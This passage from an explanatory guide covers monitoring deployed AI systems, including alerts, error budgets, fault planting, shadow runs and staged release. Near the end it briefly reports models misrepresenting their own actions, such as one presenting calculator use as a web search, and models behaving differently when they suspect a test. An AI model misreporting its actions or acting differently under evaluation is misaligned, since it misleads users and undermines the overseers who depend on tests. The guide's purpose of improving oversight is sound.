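Simpler rules work worse because they alert too often or too late. An alert that fires whenever the failure rate exceeds 0.1% over ten minutes could go off 144 times a day at a service that still meets its monthly target. Waiting until failures have lasted an hour removes most of those alerts, but a complete outage would then cause 140% of the month's allowed failures before the alert fired.

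The retailer can set a separate error budget for cost by counting any conversation that costs more than 15p as a failure. With 300,000 conversations a month and a 99% target, the budget allows 3,000 failures. The script that requested 5,000 essays at 20p each would exceed that limit in one night, and the one-hour rule would page someone early on.

A budget also lets a team decide in advance when to stop making changes. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has overspent its four-week budget halts all releases except urgent and security fixes. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority fix, and the chief technology officer settles disagreements. Before a freeze, according to Google Cloud, alerts go to the reliability engineers, who call in the developers if they need help. The retailer's freeze should include the assistant's instructions,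 since a new sentence there can do as much damage as new code.

### Which quality and bias signals fit this scheme

Error-budget alerts work when traffic is high and software can detect within seconds whether a request failed. They suit failed refund calls, empty answers, stray foreign characters and messages that went through while a guardrail was down.

The share of wrong answers is a poor fit for these alerts. If the retailer tolerates 5% wrong answers, the one-hour page goes off only when 14.4 × 5%, or 72%, of answers are wrong. A rise to 15% would be a serious decline, but it would never do more than open a ticket. Google points out that with a 90% target the one-hour page can never go off, because even a total failure uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour. The page can go off only with targets above about 93%.

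Grading errors can also trigger false alerts. The automated judge in the earlier example fails 6.7% of answers when only 2% are bad. The retailer has to correct that figure before comparing it with the 5% budget, because otherwise a ticket would stay open permanently.

Low traffic has the opposite effect. The lender scores about 12 applications an hour, and a 99.9% target allows fewer than nine failures a month, so a single failed request would page someone. Google suggests sending artificial requests, combining related services, retrying failures automatically or accepting a lower target. Artificial requests can hide a fault if they succeed while real ones fail, because they lower the measured failure rate. For the lender, an automatic retry is probably enough, because an applicant can wait a minute.

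Bias can't have an error budget, because nobody can tell whether a single refusal was biased. The selection-rate ratio, calibration, drift and sampled answer quality belong in a review queue, where a named person examines them by a fixed date. The exception is a sudden collapse in a group's approval rate, which deserves a page because the most likely cause is broken data and more people are wrongly refused every hour. If the lender normally approves half of a group's applicants, 20 refusals in a row would happen by chance about once in a million times.

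### Who responds, and what they may do alone

The retailer's agreement might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Who responds, and how soon | What they may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Refunds go to the wrong customers | Engineer on duty, within 15 minutes | Stop refunds or shut down the assistant |
| High | The guard on requests has failed | Engineer on duty, within 30 minutes | Switch to the backup guard; undo the last release |
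| Medium | Wrong answers stay above 5% for three days | Head of service quality, next working day | Send the affected topic to staff |
| Low | More conversations fall under "other" | Product manager, weekly review | Have staff read a larger sample |

A highly unusual figure may be harmless, so an alert's severity should reflect how much harm the fault does and whether anyone can undo it. Similarly, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, based on interviews at hospitals, recommends matching how much an alert interrupts people to how critical it is.

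The engineer on duty needs the authority to stop refunds at 3 a.m. without first finding a manager. At 100 refunds a day, a needless six-hour pause delays about 25 of them, which does much less harm than paying strangers all night. Restarting is less urgent, so the retailer can require a second person to agree that the fault is gone.

Each alert also needs a runbook, a short guide to what the alert means and what to check. *Fueling the AI SRE* reports that monday.com's runbooks were scattered across old documents and chat messages, or existed only in the memory of engineers who had left. The company now provides runbooks along with its shared alert templates and makes some alerts mandatory.

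Some evidence suggests that this preparation helps. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers resolved incidents faster when a troubleshooting guide existed, but the guides may not explain the whole difference, because they may be more common for familiar problems, which are easier to fix. Incidents that monitors detected reached the right team on the first attempt 90.7% of the time, partly because alert titles named the faulty service.

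Some incidents must also be reported by law. Sidhu and colleagues list the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights count as serious incidents. Once the high-risk rules cover the lender in December 2027, it may have to report a fault that made its model discriminate, so the person who receives bias alerts needs to know whom to tell.

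In the same paper, Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines under which an organisation would set a target for its average detection delay, decide what happens when it misses the target, and record its tolerance for false alarms and missed problems. It would also reset thresholds on a schedule and after every major change. The guidelines draw on standards and earlier research, but Sidhu and colleagues did not test whether following the guidelines leads to earlier detection.

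### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many irrelevant alerts start to dismiss the relevant ones. Hospitals have studied this most. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of warnings about drugs that interact badly. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

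Many overrides are correct, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and classed only 28 of the alerts as clinically relevant. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

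Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They propose looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For example, the retailer's staff might act on 18 of the first 20 real alerts, but only 11 of 20 a year later. Counting all dismissed alerts would not isolate this decline, because that count also rises when more alerts are false.

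The number of alerts seems to affect how staff respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and could not establish the cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies on alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects. Some staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

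Removing alerts can be harmless. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted dismissing alerts unread. Their hospital removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts had probably had very little effect.

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company where one gaming service produced 300,000 alerts a day. A small model filtered out about 95% of them. That still left ten a minute, so a language model grouped the rest, decided whether anyone needed to act and suggested a cause. Average recovery time fell from 156 minutes to 21. These figures compare the service before and after the change, with no similar service as a control, so other improvements may have contributed.

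Simply ranking alerts by severity and keeping only the high-severity ones removed about 84% of the total, though less accurately than the model did. The company's engineers accepted more than 80% of the system's proposals to remove duplicate alert rules, but only about a quarter of its proposals to change a threshold. An organisation with too many alerts can therefore start by merging duplicate rules, which carries little risk.

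Alert filters can hide real faults. Yu and colleagues trained theirs to treat alerts that go off nearly all the time as noise, but a fault that has existed since launch could also set off alerts constantly. Sidhu and colleagues would forbid any filter from hiding severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly, and would keep its rules open to audit.

Generative AI seems to have too few monitors as well as too many false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of monitor-reported generative AI incidents at Microsoft were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Generative AI had about 26 different monitors per 100 such incidents, compared with 74 in other services. People reported 13.7% of incidents in other services and about three times that share in generative AI. Cutting alerts across all services would worsen the gap in monitoring.

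### Responses in order of severity

An operator can respond to a confirmed problem in five ways, from mildest to most severe:

1. More human review: the lender sends a wider range of scores to loan officers.
2. Narrower use: the assistant still tracks parcels but no longer issues refunds.
3. A simpler system: the lender uses a short scorecard, or the retailer shows customers approved text.
4. Rollback: engineers restore the previous version.
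5. Shutdown: staff take over all the work, or the service stops.

The engineer should be able to choose the remedy that suits the fault, without trying each in turn. If refunds are going to the wrong people, the engineer stops refunds at once. If a release an hour ago caused the fault, rolling it back may be the quickest and least disruptive fix.

Staff time limits human review. The lender's officers spend about 30 hours a week on 300 borderline cases, at six minutes each. Reviewing all 2,000 applications would take 200 hours. The lender has to decide beforehand which applications could wait, or its officers will rush the reviews and accept the model's recommendations without checking them.

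Rollback fails when the cause lies outside the software. An older loan model won't predict better after interest rates rise, and an earlier version of an assistant may still quote an outdated returns policy. Among Microsoft's severe generative AI incidents, engineers resolved 15.2% by rollback and only 7.6% by changing code, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. Improvised fixes resolved 22.4%, and another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than others, which is a good reason to have a way to limit harm before anyone knows the cause.

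*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes giving a system one of five official states, each with a set response: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance or blocked. The state depends partly on a score based on gaps in error rates between groups, the disagreement between fairness measures, and how sensitive that disagreement is to the decision threshold.

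Alsayed tried this offline on face-recognition data, with one model and two retrained versions. The original was in "escalated governance". One retrained version had much smaller gaps between groups and moved to "restricted". The other was less accurate than the original (75.1% against 78.1%) and its gaps were as wide or slightly wider, yet it moved to the milder state of "reassessment required". Its fairness measures disagreed less, which raised its score. But restrictions shouldn't be relaxed just because the measures agree, since they can agree that a model treats people badly. Also, no single set of positive weights in the published formula can produce all three reported scores. Named states with agreed responses are still useful, but an operator should base them on the harm itself.

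### When automatic retraining makes matters worse

Retraining can't repair a broken data feed, and if the retraining uses recent data, the model learns the feed's errors. Engineers then have to correct the model too after they repair the feed.

The lender also has no final outcomes for its newest loans. At the earlier default rates of 1% within three months and 5% within a year, a model trained on three-month-old loans as if they were finished will estimate about a fifth of the true risk. Waiting for complete outcomes avoids this error, but the training data will then be at least a year old.

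Automatic changes can also make the problem worse, as the resets did in Han and Qu's forecasting experiments. Even a deliberate correction can fail, as Alsayed's less accurate version shows.

The lender can let an alert start the training of a new model, as long as a person decides whether to release it. That person would first check the data, then compare the old and new models on recent loans not used to develop either one, with separate results for each group. Fully automatic retraining is easier to defend for something like delivery-time forecasts, where actual delivery times are known within days and software can restore the old model before a bad one does much harm.

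### When a supplier changes the model

The retailer rents its language model, so the supplier can change the assistant's behaviour overnight. The best time to prepare is before signing the contract, when the retailer can ask for a fixed model version, notice of changes, a minimum period before the supplier withdraws an old version, and a version identifier with every answer. A small customer may get only some of these.

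A fixed version doesn't prevent every change. Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025 came from the systems that ran its models, so a customer could have had worse answers even though the model hadn't changed. The daily test questions are the retailer's main protection. If the score drops on a day when the retailer changed nothing, it can skip its own search step and send the same questions and policy documents straight to the supplier's model. If the answers are still worse than before, the supplier's model is the likely cause; otherwise, the retailer should check its search step.

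The retailer can then return to an older version, have staff handle the affected topics or switch to another supplier. It should also send the supplier examples with times and version identifiers, because engineers can do little with a complaint that "the answers got worse". In 10% of the severe incidents at Microsoft, the fix came from outside the company, for example when a customer rewrote its prompts or moved to a more stable model.

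Suppliers limit reliability too. If the supplier's service fails 0.5% of the time, the retailer can't meet a 99.9% target with that supplier alone. A backup that handles nine out of ten of those failures would cut the failure rate to 0.05%, half the 0.1% error budget. Thurgood's policy lets a team keep working on new features instead of reliability after an outage in another team's service, provided the other team has frozen its releases to fix the problem. The retailer can't impose that condition on a supplier, so it needs its own rule for when to switch to the backup.

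A backup model needs its own baseline, since it will word answers differently and may trigger the guardrails more often. The retailer should run the daily test questions on it as well, because the backup's supplier can also change its model without notice.

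## Testing the monitors before launch

A monitor is software and can be faulty. If an engineer connects the lender's income check to the wrong column, the chart may stay reassuringly flat for months. An organisation has to look for such faults itself, since Naveed and colleagues found few published tests in live production. It makes sense to start with tests on old data, which are cheap and harm nobody, and to involve customers last.

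### Replaying past data

The lender replays the past year's applications through its monitors week by week. Suppose it has 12 weekly monitors with three-sigma limits. Over 624 checks, chance alone should trigger about two alerts. If the replay triggers 11, staff look up what happened in those weeks. Two of the 11 might reflect real faults that nobody noticed at the time. If most of the others fall around Christmas, the lender needs a seasonal baseline and can leave the limits alone.

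The lender should choose its limits using one period and count false alarms in another, or the count will be too low. Even if the monitor raises no false alarms in 52 weeks, the true rate could still be as high as three a year. The replay also has to release each repayment record on the date it would have arrived. Otherwise the monitor appears to detect within a week a fault that would take a year to detect in practice.

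Replaying a language model means generating new answers. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations, removed the old model's answers, had the new model write replacements and counted the undesirable ones. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the retailer's replay suggests that 2% of answers will misstate a policy, a live rate of 1.3% or 3% would therefore be unsurprising.

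Some forecasts were much worse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 answers in live use, while the replay had predicted 1.7. An alert set at five times the forecast would have gone off immediately. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live one.

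The replay was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, it was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

Before its first launch, the retailer has only conversations between customers and staff, so it should expect larger errors. When OpenAI used public chatbot conversations instead of its own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The replay may also miss rare faults. With 10,000 past conversations, a fault that affects one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing. The retailer also needs a copy of its order system for the test, or the replay will issue real refunds.

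### Planting faults

A replay without known faults measures false alarms. To measure missed problems, the lender inserts a fault into the old data at a random week and records whether an alert follows, and how soon. Here are invented results for 100 runs of each fault, each lasting six months after the fault begins:

| Planted fault | Monitor that should react | Caught | Median delay |
|---|---|---:|---:|
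| Income and debt columns swapped | Median of each input | 100 | 1 day |
| 10% of one group's approvals turned into refusals | Weekly approval rate by group | 98 | 5 weeks |
| An older, weaker model in place of the current one | Early defaults compared with estimates | 58 | 5 months |

The lender can rely on its data checks, but it now knows that a weaker model could run for months without an alert. The lender can use a more sensitive test, such as CUSUM, or send more cases to loan officers in the first months.

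The delays can also reveal errors in the monitor. If the group in the second row has 200 applicants a week and a normal approval rate of 64%, a three-sigma limit should take a median of about five weeks to detect the change. A measured delay of 20 weeks would suggest a programming error.

A monitor that catches every planted fault may still miss others. If it missed 1% of faults, it would catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. So catching all 300 planted faults is evidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With 30 faults and no misses, the rate could be almost 10%. These limits apply only to faults of the kind and size that the lender planted. Swapping 300 columns doesn't test whether the monitor would catch a slow decline in accuracy, and repeating the same swap 300 times amounts to one test.

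Faults that have already happened elsewhere are good ones to plant. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve*, a study of predicting deaths in intensive care, lists several that the researchers found in their own software, none of which produced an error message. Two laboratory values came from the wrong source fields, and some inputs dated from after the moment of prediction. The software also filled in missing values differently in training and in use, which changed the AUROC by 0.13 on one dataset.

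*The ML Test Score*, Google's 2017 checklist for machine learning systems, suggests running small live experiments with a deliberately worse model to learn how test scores relate to real results. This is reasonable for film recommendations, but the lender should run its worse model only where nobody acts on the output, since a wrong refusal can leave an applicant without a loan.

### Shadow runs

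In a shadow run, the system processes live inputs but its outputs affect nobody. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London in the first half of 2024. The hospital had a model predict how long heart patients would stay, but hid the predictions from clinicians. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends a silent trial to check whether data arrive on time, whether probabilities are calibrated and how many alerts staff would receive.

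Systems can do worse in silent trials, where their predictions are recorded but not used, than on past data. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI scan. In a 13-month silent trial covering 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in earlier validation. A monitor set to alert below 0.62 would have flagged the overall result before the hospital used any of the predictions.

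Drift explained part of the fall. The model's most predictive input was whether the reason for the appointment was recorded as "None Given". That label applied to 13–15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but to only 5–6% by the time the hospital began acting on predictions. With all other reasons grouped together, a drop from 14% to 5.5% gives a population stability index of about 0.09. The usual rule ignores values below 0.1, so this large change in the model's most important input would not have prompted an investigation.

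An AI agent that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy also did worse in a silent trial that ran from May to July 2025. According to *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, the agent's severity grades matched human review in 62% of 884 notes. The researchers attributed the decline to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases.

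A shadow run therefore gives a better baseline than old data, but if its figure is lower, somebody has to decide whether that is good enough before treating it as normal. The organisation should write down in advance what result would stop the launch. There is little formal guidance on this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found none for silent trials in healthcare.

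Disagreements during a shadow run make good test cases. *GoniOwl* describes image-recognition software that helps prevent collisions at an X-ray research facility. From July 2025 to February 2026, the software ran in the background while staff used their existing methods. It was right 99% of the time and answered "undetermined" in the other 1%, while human operators and an older image method were each right 96% of the time. The team saved every image on which the methods disagreed and can test each new version on them. The retailer could do the same when the assistant and a member of staff disagree about a refund. It should also check a sample of cases where they agree, because both may have misread the policy.

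Shadow runs are usually too short to estimate how often a monitor will raise false alarms. A monitor that averages six a year has a 40% chance of producing none in eight weeks. A shadow run also tests the assistant only one reply at a time, because the customer responds to the staff member's reply, not the assistant's.

### Staged release

The retailer next opens the assistant to a small, random share of customers. The size of this first stage depends on the rise in failures that it needs to reveal. Suppose 2% of customers normally complain, each customer has one conversation, and 5% of the retailer's 10,000 daily customers get the assistant. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the formula used earlier for graded answers gives:

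| Complaints rise from 2% to | Customers needed | Days at 500 customers a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | 5,200 | 11 |
| 3% | 1,400 | 3 |
| 4% | 390 | 1 |

Staging a release limits the harm while staff confirm a problem. It doesn't make detection faster, because a full release would reach 1,400 customers within hours. If confirmation takes two days and complaints have risen to 3%, a full release causes about 200 extra complaints, compared with ten for a release to 5% of customers. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached every user before the company understood the problem.

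A first stage includes too few customers to reliably reveal rare failures. The retailer would need about 30,000 customers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects one customer in 10,000. Guardrails therefore have to limit the damage from such failures. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting agents with limited privileges, explicit human approval and a tested fallback. The retailer could have staff approve every refund in the first week.

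Releasing a model in small stages also exposes basic technical faults, such as Breck and colleagues' example of a new model that older servers can't load. Many of the Google teams they interviewed released models gradually, usually because their software made it easy. One team without such software tried it once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do it again. An organisation should therefore build the switch that controls which version each customer gets before it needs one.

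### Rehearsing the response

A full test of an alert includes checking that it reaches a person. The retailer can plant a critical fault in a test copy of the assistant, send the alert through the real system at night, and time the engineer's response. This may reveal that the phone number belongs to someone who has left the company.

Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise rollbacks when there is no emergency. A practice run can reveal that the old version no longer works with the current order system, or that the supplier has withdrawn the model behind it. After the rollback, the engineer should send a few test questions to confirm that the old version is the one answering.

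A shutdown rehearsal tests whether the switch works and whether staff can take over the AI system's conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, about 417 arrive in an average hour. If each takes a person six minutes, the retailer needs 42 people working at once. If it has only 15, it has to prepare approved text, a callback form or shorter opening hours before launch.

### When a monitor goes silent

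A chart without alerts looks the same whether the service is healthy or the monitor has stopped. Each monitor should therefore record when it completes each check and how many items the check covered. A separate program raises an alert when a record is late. This program should run on different servers from the monitor, since one power failure could otherwise stop both.

The number of items matters because a monitor can keep running on no data. If a broken connection delivers no graded answers, poorly written software may report a failure rate of zero. The monitor should instead report "no data" and treat that as a fault. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* describes software that compares the number of records going in with the number coming out each month, a simple check that caught two early bugs. The software also stops with an error when it finds an unfamiliar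 column heading, so that a change in format can't silently remove data.

Guardrails need a live test too. Once an hour, the retailer can send the assistant a harmless test message that the guard must flag, and call an engineer if two in a row get through. The program that checks for late records can also fail, so it should message the engineer on duty every morning. If no message arrives, the engineer knows to check the program.

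### The ML Test Score and later checklists

Several of these ideas have a long history at Google. The ML Test Score has 28 tests in four groups, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. The seven monitoring tests ask whether:

- the team hears about changes in the systems that supply its data
- inputs obey the expected rules
- the training and live software calculate inputs identically
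- the model is recent enough
- its calculations stay free of impossible numbers
- speed and memory use hold up
- predictions on live data stay accurate

Under Breck and colleagues' rubric, a team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the team's four group totals, so excellent data tests can't make up for missing monitoring. In interviews with 36 Google teams, Breck and colleagues found that each test was used by at most 80% of the teams. Comparing training and live inputs was among the least common tests, although differences between them had caused problems for many teams. Some teams had no monitoring of their own because they expected the larger service's monitoring to catch faults, but a small system's errors can be hidden by the normal variation of a large one.

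As Narla points out, none of the seven monitoring tests covers fairness. None involves planting a fault to see whether an alert follows, either. The list by Naveed and colleagues adds fairness between groups, harmful content and whether generated answers match their sources. For agents, it covers the steps as well as the final result. Under the pathology guidance, a change to an agent's prompts, permissions or documents is also a reason to consider testing again. The 2017 list is still a good starting point for the lender, but the retailer needs the later additions.

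### What these tests can miss

When people plant faults to test a monitor, they choose ones they have already imagined. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after launch, describes models whose predicted probabilities became wrong even though they still ranked patients well. Other models got worse because staff had changed how they worked, while the patients stayed much the same. A lender that tested its monitors only with broken data would not learn whether they could catch either problem. It helps to have someone outside the monitoring team choose the faults and keep the dates secret.

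Early users can differ from later ones. Volunteers tend to be more patient and more interested in technology, so users for the first stage should be chosen at random. But even a random group changes its habits. For example, customers who learn that the assistant can issue refunds may request more of them. Amsterdam's welfare model also behaved differently in its pilot than in its tests.

Recent language models often consider the possibility that they are being tested, so a baseline from tests may not match their live behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

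Models sometimes do worse in safety tests than in live use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in tests and in similar live situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. If an agent breaks a rule in 4% of test cases but only 2% of live ones, an alert set at 6% won't go off until the live rate has tripled.

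Replayed conversations reduce this problem. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all traditional test cases as tests. The retailer should therefore take its first baseline from replayed conversations and the shadow run, and check it again after the first stage.

### A launch checklist for the assistant

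The retailer's head of service quality signs this list before launch. The figures come from the invented examples. The daily limits for refunds and spending apply once every customer has access.

| Check | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 13 weeks | At most 13 false alarms | Staff have time to investigate one a week |
| Planted refunds that break the rules | None of 300 paid | Supports a miss rate below about 1% for such refunds |
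| Refunds without staff approval | At most £100, and never above the order price | Limits the loss from a single mistake |
| Guard model's score | Pass to staff at 0.8 | Interrupts about 50 harmless ten-message conversations a day; 0.5 would interrupt about 490 |
| Rollback rehearsal | Complete within 15 minutes | About 100 conversations start in that time |
| First stage | 5% of customers for seven days | Reaches 3,500 customers and includes a weekend |
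| Complaints in the first stage | Stop at 84 | Chance would cause this about 5% of the time at the normal 2% rate; a rise to 3% would almost always reach it |
| Graded answers | Alert at 52 wrong out of 820 | Gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% |
| 200 daily test questions | Alert at 12 newly wrong and at most two newly right | Chance would cause such a split about twice a year |
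| Daily refunds | Investigate above 120, or 160 on Mondays | Roughly the point where silence costs more than a £200 investigation |
| 1,000 message pairs that differ only in age | Investigate if 40 of 60 differing results favour the same age | Chance would cause this about one time in 70 |
| Daily spending | Alert above £600 | Allows for a sale with 50% more conversations; the night of scripted essays cost £1,400 |
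| Hourly monitors | Call an engineer after two hours without a result | Allows one late check; about eight refunds go out in that time |
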